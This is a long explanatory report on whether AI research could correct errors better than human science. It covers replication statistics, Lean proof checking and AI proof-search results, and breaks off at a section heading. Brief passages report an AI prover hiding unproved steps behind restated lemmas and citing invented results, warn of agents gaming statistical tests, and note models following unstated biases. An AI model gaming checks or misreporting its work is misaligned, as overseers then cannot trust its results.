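# Machine-checked proofs, complete records and cheap replication: could AI science correct its errors better than human science?

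## How human science corrects errors, and the case that AI science could do better

Science corrects itself when researchers find mistakes in published work and stop relying on them. Referees read a paper before a journal accepts it. Later researchers build on the result and sometimes notice that it does not hold. A few rerun the analysis or repeat the experiment. If a mistake is serious, the authors publish a correction, or the journal formally withdraws the paper by issuing a retraction. Each of these steps requires somebody to spend time on another person's finished work, and in most fields few people have a reason to.

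AI systems now do some research. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses "AI scientist" to mean a system that generates hypotheses, plans experiments and carries out whole research projects with minimal human supervision. Such systems make mistakes, as people do, but several researchers expect that the systems' work could become easier to trust than human work, because a computer can check a proof line by line, a log can record every step of a study, and another machine can rerun the code or repeat the study for little money. This claim is about the reliability of results and leaves open whether the systems are safe. Assessing it requires knowing how well human science finds and removes its own errors.

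### Why errors survive

Refereeing is the only organised check that most papers get. Referees usually work from the manuscript, without pay. They judge whether the methods and conclusions look sound, but seldom rerun experiments or analyses.

After publication, correcting an error depends on other researchers reusing the work, which can take decades. The New York Times (2026) gives the example of Monte Verde, a hunting camp in Chile that archaeologists discovered in 1976 and judged to be about 14,500 years old. Almost fifty years passed before an independent team repeated the study and concluded that people lived there sometime between 4,200 and 8,200 years ago. The original researchers dispute the new date.

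Scientists also get little career reward for checking each other's work. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, repeated a published AI study and could not match its results, but a journal rejected the replication paper for lack of novelty. The US National Institutes of Health plans to fund replications and create a journal to publish them. Jeremy Berg, who once directed one of its institutes, said that more places to publish will not by themselves make universities value replications when they hire and promote.

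Other results are never published. Weech (2026), in *Research-grade AI*, describes a project that followed more than 5,000 hypotheses that researchers had entered in a registry of economic trials before running the trials. Eight to nine years later, the project could find publicly available results for only 42% of them. Readers of the published papers cannot tell how many failed tests went unreported.

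Published refutations also spread slowly. Tomašev and colleagues point to "zombie citations", where researchers keep citing and building on an invalidated finding for years because nothing alerts them to the refutation.

### Reproduction, replication and provenance

Suppose a team tests whether text-message reminders bring more people to a clinic for a flu vaccine. It sends reminders to a random half of 2,000 patients and reports that 46% of the reminded patients came, compared with 40% of the others, a claimed effect of six percentage points.

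A *reproduction* repeats the analysis on the team's own data to see whether it gives the six points again. If it fails, the likely causes are a slip in the code, a mistyped number or an incomplete description of the method. Success shows little more than that the arithmetic was right. If the clinic's software had recorded some visits twice, a reproduction would return the same wrong number every time.

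A *replication* tests the claim with new evidence, for instance by sending reminders to patients at another clinic. This is a much more direct test of whether reminders work, but the result is harder to interpret. If the second clinic's patients already get reminders from their pharmacy, the effect could disappear there even though the first study was correct.

A test of *robustness*, in which other analysts take the original data and make different but defensible choices, such as adjusting for age or dropping patients whose phone numbers no longer worked, falls between these. The three terms follow WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?*, a plain-language summary of recent work.

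*Provenance* is the record of where a result came from. The textbook chapter *Replication* applies the word to the numbers in a paper and to the steps that lead from raw data to each of them. For the six points, those steps would include the export from the clinic's appointment system, the script that removed duplicate entries, and the decision to exclude, say, 130 patients. The record would also include the order of events. The final data file and analysis code look the same whether the team settled on the exclusion rule before or after seeing the results, but if it did so after, it may have picked, perhaps unintentionally, the rule that produced an effect.

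### How much error the existing checks leave behind

The largest body of evidence comes from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme that began in 2019 with funding from DARPA, the US defence research agency. Its 865 researchers drew on 3,900 papers published in social and behavioural science journals from 2009 to 2018. *Nature* published the main results in April 2026.

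In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) looked for the data behind a sample of 600 papers, writing to the authors where necessary. They obtained the authors' data for 144 papers (24.0%) and could rebuild the dataset from its original sources for another 38, which left 418 with no dataset to test. They tested 143 papers. Under the strict standard, which required every statistic for a claim to match the published one, 53.6% reproduced. Under a looser standard, which allowed effects to differ by up to 15% and p-values by up to 0.05, 73.5% did. Roughly one in eight of the 600 papers was confirmed exactly.

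The materials available to the checkers made a large difference. The accepted manuscript of Miske and colleagues gives the breakdown, though its totals differ slightly from the published ones. When the team tested several claims from one paper, each counted as a fraction of that paper, so some of the counts are decimals.

| What the checkers had | Papers | Reproduced precisely | Reproduced at least approximately |
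|---|---|---|---|
| The authors' data and code | 83.2 | 75.0% | 88.1% |
| The authors' data, no code | 22.1 | 43.2% | 72.9% |
| Data rebuilt from original sources | 39.7 | 11.0% | 38.1% |

Data sharing varied widely by field. The team could get data for 54.1% of the political science papers and 2.9% of those in education.

Newer papers have the same problem. *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science* (Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio, 2026) reports on an Institute for Replication project in which 67 teams tried to reproduce 64 articles published in the journal *Psychological Science* in 2024 and 2025. When the teams started from the authors' final dataset, 58.2% of the articles were fully reproducible and 9.0% not at all. When they started from the raw data, only 28.4% were fully reproducible and 37.3% not at all. The difference comes from the steps before the final analysis,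 which include cleaning the data, excluding cases and constructing variables. Authors had shared complete final datasets for 74.6% of the articles but complete raw data for only 46.3%. In the reminder study, the equivalent would be a final file of 1,870 patients that reproduces the six-point result but gives outsiders no way to see how 2,000 patients became 1,870.

The same teams found at least one coding error or reporting inconsistency in about 63% of the articles. Most were minor, but in two fifths of the affected articles a problem could have changed the estimates or their interpretation. Of the packages with a clear explanatory file, 87.5% reproduced fully from the final data, compared with 48.3% of those with an unclear file and about the same share of those with none. The groups are small, and the difference may arise because careful researchers write both better code and better explanations.

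Preregistration is supposed to establish the order of decisions by having researchers file their plan before the study. It did so only partly, since 42 of 50 preregistered articles departed from their plans, and 17 of those disclosed none of the departures. Some teams also found packages that seemed to have changed after publication, so a checker can't be sure which version the paper was based on.

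Analysts can get different results from the same data without anyone making a mistake, because correct code still leaves room for their choices. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five analysts independently reanalysed the data for one claim from each of 100 studies. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 of the original effect on Cohen's *d*, a scale that expresses a difference between groups in standard deviations, and 57% came within 0.2. In their conclusions, 74% agreed with the original, 24% found no effect or nothing conclusive, and 2% found the opposite.

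Replication had the lowest success rate. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) repeated tests of 274 claims from 164 papers, with samples large enough that the typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. It found a statistically significant result in the original direction for 49.3% of the papers. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications.

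This does not mean that the error rate is one half. The project repeated only positive findings, which chance makes more likely to be overestimates than underestimates, so somewhat smaller effects were to be expected in the replications. Feasibility partly determined which studies the teams could repeat. No replication is exact, either. Someone repeating a 2009 study of American political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus, for example, has to decide whether to use Obama or the current president. The replication rate also depends on how success is judged, and thirteen methods gave rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026), in *Evaluation of replication success*, tested such methods numerically and concluded that one original study and one replication often contain too little information for a firm verdict.

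Earlier projects had similar results. The New York Times reports that a team led by the psychologist Brian Nosek replicated the results of 39 of 100 psychology papers, and that fewer than half of 50 cancer biology experiments were replicated successfully. All these figures come from the social sciences, psychology and one area of biomedicine, so they do not show how often results replicate across science as a whole.

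### Two cases from mathematics

Mathematics has no samples and no measurement error, so a sufficiently patient reader can in principle settle whether a proof is correct. In practice, this can take a great deal of patience. In 1998 Thomas Hales submitted to the *Annals of Mathematics* a proof of the Kepler conjecture, the claim that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. The editors had reason to be cautious, because another mathematician had published a 100-page proof in 1993 and readers soon found errors in it. Hales's proof ran to hundreds of pages and relied on very large computer calculations.

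Twelve referees reviewed Hales's proof. According to Cambridge University Press, they worked for years, checked many parts carefully and found no errors, but lacked the time and energy to verify everything. They said they were 99% certain it was correct. Robert MacPherson, an editor of the journal, wrote to Hales that the referees had been unable to certify the proof and never would, because they had "run out of energy". The full proof appeared almost eight years after submission. By then Hales had started Flyspeck, a project to have computers check the entire argument down to the axioms, which eventually succeeded.

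Hales's referees tried to check every step, but readers of a paper by Vladimir Voevodsky, a winner of the Fields Medal, had seen no need to. Quanta Magazine (2015) reports that in 1999 Voevodsky discovered an error in the paper, written seven years earlier. The error emerged while he was lecturing on the material at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where a colleague, Pierre Deligne, took notes and checked each step. A key lemma was false as stated. Since 1993 several groups of mathematicians had studied the paper in seminars and used it in their own work without noticing the error. Voevodsky proved a weaker lemma that was enough for every application, and published the corrected argument in 2006.

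In a passage that Nautilus quotes, Voevodsky attributes this to readers, who hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it is hard to follow, resembles arguments they know to be right, and comes from an author they trust. Proofs rest on other proofs, so an undetected flaw passes to every proof that relies on it. The discovery also had an effect that a count of errors would not include, because Voevodsky dropped a promising new line of work for fear of making a mistake that nobody would catch.

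### The argument in five premises

The hope that AI research could do better is spread over several authors, most of whom defend only a part of it. Assembled, the argument looks like this:

1. AI research can leave complete artifacts that others can check: formal proofs, data, code, and a trace, meaning a stored log of what the system read, wrote, ran and received.
2. Checking those artifacts is cheap.
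3. The checks catch the errors that matter.
4. The checkers do not share the author's errors.
5. When a check fails, people and AI systems change what they believe and what they build on.

If all of this is true, errors in AI research should be found sooner than errors in human research and do less damage in the meantime. This conclusion depends on every premise. For example, a complete log is useless if nobody has the resources to read it, and a failed check doesn't correct the error if everyone keeps citing the result.

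The oldest part of the case is mathematicians' idea that computers could make checking easier. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Univalent Foundations* gives Voevodsky's estimate that mathematical work is 5% creative insight and 95% self-verification, with more original ideas taking more work to verify. Voevodsky wanted to reduce that work with proof assistants, programs in which a computer checks every step of a formally written proof. Hales turned to the same tools to avoid relying on exhausted referees. The Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Voevodsky’s Mathematical Revolution* reports a talk in which Voevodsky predicted that mathematicians would stop counting a theorem as proved until a computer had verified it, and so would rely much less on trust in the author. These arguments apply directly to AI mathematicians, though they were not made about them, because the check does not depend on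 who or what wrote the proof.

Pratt's *Symposium* (2026) is the fullest proposal for complete records in empirical research. It describes a framework in which AI agents publish their data, analyses and arguments to a shared history that no one can alter, with an author and date on every entry. Each argument must list its claims, the evidence for each and the assumptions it makes without evidence. Agents correct an earlier entry by publishing a new one beside it. Pratt would have them publish everything they do, including dead ends and negative results. People rarely document such work because doing it properly takes enormous effort, but an agent can document it as it goes along. The record lets later readers decide whether a finding is supported well enough for their purpose, though Pratt does not claim that it makes the finding true. The same evidence might justify a cheap follow-up experiment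 but not a clinical recommendation.

Tomašev and colleagues cite Pratt for what they call the "intrinsic auditability" of AI science. Most of a human scientist's reasoning is lost by the time the paper appears. It may be possible to store an AI scientist's full reasoning traces, intermediate data and code, at least for a while, and to search them for incompetence or fraud. In the vaccine reminder example, such a log would show whether the rule that removed 130 patients came before or after the first look at the results.

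The usual proposal is to have another AI system read a log of that size. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) presents a research system with "audit agents" that search its records for errors in its claims. Weech hopes for "push-button reproducibility checks", a tool that would take a paper's data and code and report whether they reproduce its results. Such a tool would make routine the kind of check that the Institute for Replication needed 67 teams to do for 64 articles.

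Advocates have said less about the remaining premises, and they mostly discuss how to design institutions. Tomašev and colleagues propose paying for replication with part of the revenue from an AI scientist's findings. That money would go into escrow, and an independent laboratory would receive a bounty to repeat the work. The escrow would pay out in full only if the replication succeeded. To prevent collusion between authors and auditors, a lottery would assign the auditors, who would not know whose work they were checking or what other auditors were finding. These measures address collusion, but they are not enough to ensure that checkers do not share the author's errors, because two systems with similar training could make the same mistake without colluding. Pratt touches on a related point. The Symposium specification warns agents not to treat several pieces of evidence as corroboration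 when they trace back to one source.

Tomašev and colleagues want a failed replication to update a shared graph of which findings depend on which. Everyone doing follow-up work would be notified automatically, and results that relied on the failed one could then be withdrawn too. If mathematicians had kept such a graph in 1999, the groups that had used Voevodsky's lemma could have learned of the problem at once.

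### The opposing starting point

Others expect the same technology to make science worse at correcting its errors. In *Science’s biggest AI challenge isn’t discovery*, Cory-Wright argues that AI now produces hypotheses faster than experiments, clinical trials and peer review can test them, so plausible but untested claims may pile up. Tomašev and colleagues, who share much of this worry, write that the cost of generating an idea is approaching zero while the cost of physical testing stays the same. They also warn that agents rewarded for novel findings may learn to exploit statistical loopholes and flood the literature with results that do not reproduce.

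Pratt expects that an AI agent could plausibly generate and test dozens or hundreds of hypotheses in a day. Suppose an agent tests 100 different wordings of the vaccine reminder, none of which has any effect, using the usual threshold of p < 0.05. On average, five will look successful, and if the tests are independent, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. A human team might take years to run that many trials. A reader who can see all 100 results can tell that chance alone would produce about five successes, but if only the successes are published, the literature gains about five false findings.

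Weech adds that AI can spread existing errors, because a language model that summarises a field takes in its irreproducible papers along with the rest. Studies that rely on commercial models are also harder to repeat, since the same prompt can produce different answers and the company may withdraw the model before anyone tries.

Some critics doubt how useful the records are. *Research with AI Agents* (2026) objects that stored reasoning traces are usually too long for people to review, and cites evidence that models can follow a bias without mentioning it in their written reasoning. *DiscoveryAgent* concedes that having the trace is not enough, because its auditors missed errors where the relevant evidence was hard to locate. Delegating to AI is not an obvious remedy either. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026), the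 teams that let AI lead were worse at assessing reproducibility than teams of people alone.

Both camps accept that AI makes claims easy to produce, but they disagree about whether it makes checking them easier at the same pace. The answer may differ by field. Tomašev and colleagues expect faster progress in fields that can verify results by computation than in those that need laboratories, patients or particle accelerators.

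## How a computer checks a proof, and how AI systems use the check

The case for AI research is strongest in mathematics, where a proof assistant can check every step of a finished proof. AI developers mostly use one called Lean. A person or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language, and Lean either accepts the proof or reports where it fails.

### Statements as types, proofs as terms

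Programming languages sort data into types. The number 7 has the type `Nat`, short for natural number, and a program that multiplies 7 by a person's name fails a type check. In Lean, every mathematical statement is also a type, and the values of that type are the statement's proofs, as the textbook published by Lean's developers explains. A proof of "if P, then Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Lean users call such an expression a *term*. To check a proof, the computer works out the type of the term and compares it with the statement, which takes no understanding of the subject.

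Long terms are tedious to write, so mathematicians mostly use *tactics*, commands that build the term for them. Lean keeps track of the goals still to be proved, and each tactic proves a goal or replaces it with simpler ones. The result is still a term, which anyone can print. The course notes *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean* print the term for a tactic proof of modus ponens, the rule that Q follows from P and "if P, then Q". It is `fun f p => f p`, a function that applies the proof of "if P, then Q" to the proof of P.

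### A worked example

The proof below, adapted from an example in the textbook for Lean, shows that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem sum_of_evens {m n : Nat} (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) : IsEven (m + n) :=
  Exists.elim hm (fun r (hr : m = 2 * r) =>
  Exists.elim hn (fun s (hs : n = 2 * s) =>
    Exists.intro (r + s)
      (calc m + n
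        _ = 2 * r + 2 * s := by rw [hr, hs]
        _ = 2 * (r + s)   := by rw [Nat.mul_add])))
```

The first line defines a natural number n as even if there is some k with n = 2 × k. The theorem is about any two natural numbers m and n. It takes two proofs as inputs, `hm` that m is even and `hn` that n is even. The statement to prove, that m + n is even, comes just before the theorem's `:=`.

The proof begins by unpacking `hm`. Since m is even, some number gives m when doubled. `Exists.elim` lets the author call that number `r` and use `hr` as the name for the equation m = 2 × r. The next line does the same for n, with `s` and `hs`. To show that m + n is even, the author must supply a number that gives m + n when doubled. The author uses `Exists.intro` to supply r + s, and the `calc` block, a chain of equations, proves that this number works.

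The word `by` switches to tactics. In the first equation, `rw` (for "rewrite") replaces m with 2 × r and n with 2 × s. The second equation uses `Nat.mul_add`, a library theorem that x × (y + z) = x × y + x × z.

Suppose the author had written r × s instead of r + s. Testing the claim on m = n = 4 would not reveal the mistake, because r and s are then both 2, and 2 × (2 × 2) is 8, the right answer. Lean would still reject the proof. The theorem would need a proof that m + n = 2 × (r × s), but the `calc` block proves that m + n = 2 × (r + s), and these are different types.

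A true step also fails if it has too little justification. If the first equation cites only `hr`, Lean replaces m but not n, and reports that 2 × r + n = 2 × r + 2 × s is still unproved. A human reader would probably fill in the missing reason without noticing it was missing.

Lean usually catches such mistakes while it is assembling the term. The *kernel*, the small part of Lean that decides whether to accept a proof, then checks the finished term again. *Lecture 5 — Advanced Lean*, a second set of notes from the same course, explains that because of this check, any bugs in the tactics or in Mathlib, the large shared library of Lean definitions and theorems, can't get a false proof accepted. The kernel refers to earlier theorems by name instead of unpacking their proofs each time, which makes a library of 283,000 theorems practical.

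### Gaps and axioms

An author can leave a gap by writing `sorry` where a proof should be. Lean then treats the step as proved and prints a warning. This lets a mathematician lay out the main argument first and fill in the lemmas later.

A gap in a lemma is easy to miss because, according to Lean's reference manual, blue check marks still appear beside theorems that rely on that lemma. The command `#print axioms` lists everything that a theorem assumes without proof, directly or through its lemmas. If the theorem or any lemma it depends on uses `sorry` in place of a proof, the list includes `sorryAx`.

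Most Lean proofs may use three standard axioms. One treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. Another, the axiom of choice, lets the author pick an element from any non-empty collection. The third lets the author treat related objects as equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same fraction. Authors can also add their own axioms, which is risky. Lean's textbook shows that if an author adds one line declaring that a false statement has a proof, Lean will accept a proof that 1 = 0. The command would list that axiom too.

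### Why an untrusted author is acceptable

Finding a proof is very different from checking one. Barendregt and Wiedijk point out in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics* that no algorithm can decide for every statement whether it has a proof, but an algorithm can always decide whether a given formal text proves a given statement.

By a crude count, an author who builds a proof in ten steps, each applying one theorem from a library of 283,000, has more than 10⁵⁴ sequences to choose from, nearly all of them useless. The checker checks only the sequence the author submits, and its result doesn't depend on whether the author found that sequence by insight, luck or brute force.

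The checking program can also be short. Barendregt and Wiedijk credit the Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn with observing that even when a proof takes up several megabytes, the program only has to check whether each step obeys a small number of logical rules. A logician can read such a program, and a sceptic can write another to check the same proof. A reader therefore has to trust the checker, which can have bugs, rather than the author.

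Lean's manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious proofs, which are written to trick the software. It recommends checking both with a tool called Comparator. Someone trustworthy first writes a challenge file, which states the theorem with `sorry` in place of the proof. The untrusted author submits a separate solution. Comparator builds the solution in an isolated environment and checks that the theorem and all the definitions behind it match the challenge, that the proof uses only permitted axioms, and that the kernel accepts it. If the author had redefined "even" to make the theorem easier, the solution would fail the first check. Comparator can't check whether the challenge file means what mathematicians think it means.

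### Propose, check, revise

A language model can use the checker's error messages to improve its proof. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that works this way. The basic version starts from a Lean file that states a theorem and has `sorry` in place of a proof. Markers in the file show which parts the model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, may edit, so it can add lemmas and definitions but can't change the theorem. After each round of edits, Lean compiles the file. If that fails, the model uses the error message to guide its next edits. If a session ends with some `sorry` left, the model adds a comment on what it learned, and the next session continues from there.

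One problem DeepMind tried concerns two sets of numbers. The first contains the numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9 and so on), and the second is the equivalent in base 4 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16 and so on). The question, open since 1996, was whether the sums of a number from the first set and a number from the second make up at least some fixed share of the numbers up to N, once N is large enough.

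A version of the system that could call AlphaProof, DeepMind's earlier program for finding Lean proofs, guessed that the answer was no. It wrote a proof with several lemmas unproved and sent them to AlphaProof, which proved all but one. The model judged the remaining lemma too big and split it into three, one of them about powers of 3 that lie close to powers of 4. AlphaProof proved those as well after some more revisions.

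Tsoukalas and colleagues looked at a random sample of problems that the system had not solved. Often it had moved the whole difficulty into one lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, and marked that lemma `sorry`, even when the prompt told it not to. In other cases it left a lemma unproved and claimed it was an established result, but the result was invented. A tired reader might accept a confident reference to the literature in a prose proof, but in Lean both kinds of lemma remained visible as gaps, so the attempts counted as failures.

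The checker's verdict can also serve as a reward for training a model. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. A persuasive but wrong proof gets no reward from the checker, whereas a human or AI grader might be persuaded by it. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) explains that AlphaProof trained on about 80 million formal statements, which software had translated from ordinary mathematical problems, and that Lean's verdict could serve as the reward. Together with a geometry system, AlphaProof solved four of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal.

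However, a pass-or-fail result doesn't show how close a failed proof came. DeepMind's most elaborate version therefore uses a cheaper model to rank unfinished proofs by how plausible, clear and novel they look, and continues from the better ones. A mistaken ranking can waste money, but a wrong proof will still fail the check.

### DeepMind's search through open problems

DeepMind ran this elaborate version on 353 open problems from an online catalogue of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators. It solved nine (2.5%), two of which had been open for 56 years. Experts then confirmed that each formal statement matched the original question. Two of the nine were variants of the catalogue's problems.

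The system also tried 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a reference work on sequences such as the primes. Gemini translated these into Lean. To guard against bad translations, the system first had to prove that each formal definition gave the right opening terms of its sequence. It proved 44 conjectures that a manual review judged to be correctly translated and previously unproved.

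DeepMind puts the computing cost at a few hundred dollars for each Erdős problem solved, but this excludes spending on the 344 problems it did not solve. If it had spent $300 on every problem, for example, the total would have been about $106,000, or nearly $12,000 per solution. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) did count failures. It gave each of five AI models a budget of $300 per problem for 68 open conjectures, chosen in advance because solving any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled two, so its budget came to roughly $10,000 per solution. The other four models settled none. Epoch AI, the research group that runs the benchmark, accepted a proof only if it passed Comparator.

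The basic loop was stronger than DeepMind had expected. When later tested on the nine solved Erdős problems, it solved them all, though the elaborate version cost only a fifth to a half as much on two of the harder ones. Versions of the basic loop with smaller models solved none, and neither did AlphaProof alone, so the checker was not enough by itself. *OEIS Open* (2026) then gave general-purpose models a similar simple loop and at most $50 for each of the same 492 conjectures. The best model settled 147 (Adamczewski, 2026, *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*). The count had risen from DeepMind's 44 within three months, though the two counts may not be strictly comparable, because DeepMind's 44 had also passed a manual review.

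Most of DeepMind's successes were in combinatorics, number theory and convex optimization, where Mathlib already covers much of the background. In fields that Mathlib barely covers, someone has to formalize the basic concepts before a search like this can start.

### OpenAI's ten results and Navier–Stokes

DeepMind's system searched for its proofs in Lean, whereas OpenAI has used Lean to certify arguments that its models had already found. An earlier exercise showed why such certification was needed. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents a model's attempts at ten research-level problems and notes that, without expert review, it is hard to establish whether the attempts are correct.

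On August 1, 2026, OpenAI released new results on ten problems that had seen no progress on the main question for at least a decade. They include tighter limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space, which is related to the Kepler problem, and a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, a long-standing claim about certain groups. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal version of Astra found the arguments, people used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) puts the manuscripts at 249 pages and cites the public repository's statement that the formal proofs contain no `sorry`.

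OpenAI says the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000. The software developer Willison (2026), who read this as $2,000 per problem, pointed out that the company did not say how many other problems it had tried without success. The figure covers only the search for the arguments, not their formalization.

Five weeks later the company released a much bigger result. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. In the proof, a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force reaches unbounded speed in a finite time, while its total energy stays finite. A group of about 10,000 AI agents found the argument 88 hours after the effort began. GPT-6 Astra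 then took 17 hours to formalize and verify it in Lean.

Few people could have checked the 166-page paper in the days after its release. Quanta Magazine reports that mathematicians were confident in the result because of the Lean check.

### The cost of formalization

In 2005, Barendregt and Wiedijk estimated that formalizing one page of an undergraduate mathematics textbook took a 40-hour week, about ten times as long as writing a good informal version. At that rate, one person would need about six years to formalize a 300-page book. The formal text was about four times as long as the original. They wrote that no mathematician at the time used a proof assistant to check or develop new work.

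AI systems can now formalize research papers. *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that was given two papers on Erdős problems, along with formal statements of their seven main theorems. The system produced complete proofs of all seven, in about 27,000 lines of Lean.

In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) applies the 2005 estimate to OpenAI's paper. Cook assumes a page of research takes 20 times as much work as a textbook page, which gives 166 × 40 × 20 = 132,800 hours of human labour. OpenAI's system took 17 hours, nearly 8,000 times less.

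That ratio exaggerates the saving. The factor of 20 is a guess, and without it the human total would be 6,640 hours. The ratio also compares hours of paid human work with elapsed time, and a large AI system can do a lot of computing in 17 hours. OpenAI's announcement doesn't give a price for the formalization. A reader commenting under Cook's post estimates it at one or two million dollars, without citing a source, and calculates that human labour would have cost about ten times as much. Even if the true saving was closer to tenfold than ten-thousandfold, the work took less than a day, so a formal proof can now appear together with the paper.

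### What the kernel catches and what referees look for

The kernel applies the same rules to the last page of a proof as to the first, while human referees get tired and can't check some material at all. Avigad, in *The Mechanization of Mathematics*, recounts that more than four years passed before the referees of Hales's Kepler proof began their work in earnest, and that they warned him they lacked the resources to vouch for his computer code. In a formal proof, the kernel checks the calculations along with everything else.

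The kernel also applies the same checks however reputable the author or familiar the result. Barendregt and Wiedijk cite Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture, which says that four colours are enough for any map. The proof was wrong, and the mistake went unnoticed for many years. They also cite the classification of finite simple groups, a 10,000-page proof spread over many publications, which relied on "well-known" results, some of which turned out not to be valid. Voevodsky's false lemma was an error of the same kind. Nobody could have completed a Lean proof of it, so any formal proof that used it would have had a visible gap.

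Referees also ask whether a result is new and whether it matters, which a type check doesn't test. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro produced proofs of several Erdős problems, and Harmonic's Aristotle system formalized them in Lean. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), some of these problems already had solutions in the literature. One had appeared in China's 2012 selection test for the Mathematical Olympiad. The kernel correctly accepted these proofs, but only someone who knew the literature could tell that the results weren't new.

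The kernel also doesn't check whether a proof explains anything. It treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, because only the existence of a proof matters. Mathematicians often value the argument more than the theorem, since a new method may solve other problems. Barendregt and Wiedijk remark that with a proof assistant, a mathematician can finish a proof before fully understanding it.

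For this reason, people still want a prose version. DeepMind's mathematicians wrote out some of the system's proofs in ordinary language, and OpenAI published manuscripts with its Lean files. But the kernel checks only the Lean file. The manuscript can still contain a mistake that the formal version avoids, so a reader who wants to learn the method has to check the prose too. Tsoukalas and colleagues suggest using formal verification as a filter to decide which AI proofs are worth an expert's time.

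## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

When Lean accepts a proof, its kernel has confirmed that the proof establishes the formal statement. The kernel can't check whether that statement matches what the mathematician meant. If it doesn't, the statement is a *misformalization*, and even a correct proof of it may be useless to anyone who wanted the original theorem.

In *From 67% to 97%*, Igor Rivin (2026) gave Harmonic's Aristotle system 823 problems from a classic analysis textbook. Lean accepted Aristotle's complete proofs for 97.6% of them, but only 67.3% of its formal statements matched the problem. One problem was to show that weights of 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on can balance any whole-number weight in exactly one way. Aristotle left "in exactly one way" out of its formal statement and proved only that they can. Rivin was advertising a tool that corrects such errors, so he isn't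 a neutral source for these figures.

### A true theorem with a misleading name

The twin prime conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. In other words, there is such a pair beyond any number N. This Lean theorem looks like a proof of it:

```lean
theorem twin_primes (N : Nat) :
    ∃ p : Nat, p > N → Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2) :=
  ⟨0, fun h => absurd h (Nat.not_lt_zero N)⟩
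```

The theorem is true, and the proof has no `sorry` and no unusual axioms. The last line sets p to 0, so the proof only has to show that *if* 0 is greater than N, then both 0 and 2 are prime. But 0 is never greater than a natural number, and in logic an "if … then" statement with a false condition is true whatever follows the "then". The theorem therefore contains no information about primes. Stating the conjecture correctly requires "and" (`∧`) in place of the first arrow, and the one-line proof fails once that change is made.

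### How statements go wrong

Formal statements often lack a necessary hypothesis. One competition problem asks for a proof that 997 points in a plane have at least 1,991 different midpoints between them. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a Lean version that did not require the points to be different. If all 997 are in the same place, they have only one midpoint, so the formal statement was false.

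Hypotheses can also contradict each other. Another problem in the same paper concerns an endless repeating string of letters whose shortest period is N. The Lean version expressed "shortest" by requiring that no number below N is a period. But in Lean, 0 counts as a period of every string, because shifting a string by zero places changes nothing. No string could meet the requirement, so the theorem was *vacuous*, meaning it was true only because it applied to nothing.

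Some faults come from Mathlib's conventions. The library gives every division, square root and subtraction a value, even where ordinary mathematics leaves the result undefined or needs another kind of number. Dividing by zero gives 0, the real square root of −1 is 0, and 2 − 3 is 0 in the natural numbers. One problem that Ammanamanchi and colleagues list compares two sets. M contains the values of a² + 1 and N the values of b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. M is 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on. N has all of these and also 1, so M lies inside N. In the Lean version, b² − 4b is 0 for every b from 1 to 4, so N loses 1 and 2. N now lies inside M instead, and the formal statement that M lies inside N is false.

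A definition in a formal statement may not mean what its name suggests. Erdős's unit distance conjecture limits how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. If an author represents the plane in Lean as pairs of real numbers, the built-in distance between two points is the larger of their horizontal and vertical gaps. With half the points on a vertical segment of length 1 and the other half on a parallel segment one unit to the right, every point on the left is then exactly 1 away from every point on the right. This gives n²/4 pairs, so a two-line proof refutes the formal version of the conjecture. Morrison therefore specifies the ordinary Euclidean distance in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, a page that sets the problem for AI provers.

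Finally, the formal theorem may be weaker than the intended one because it omits part of the question, as Aristotle did with the weights, or assumes something that the original does not.

### An audit of five benchmarks

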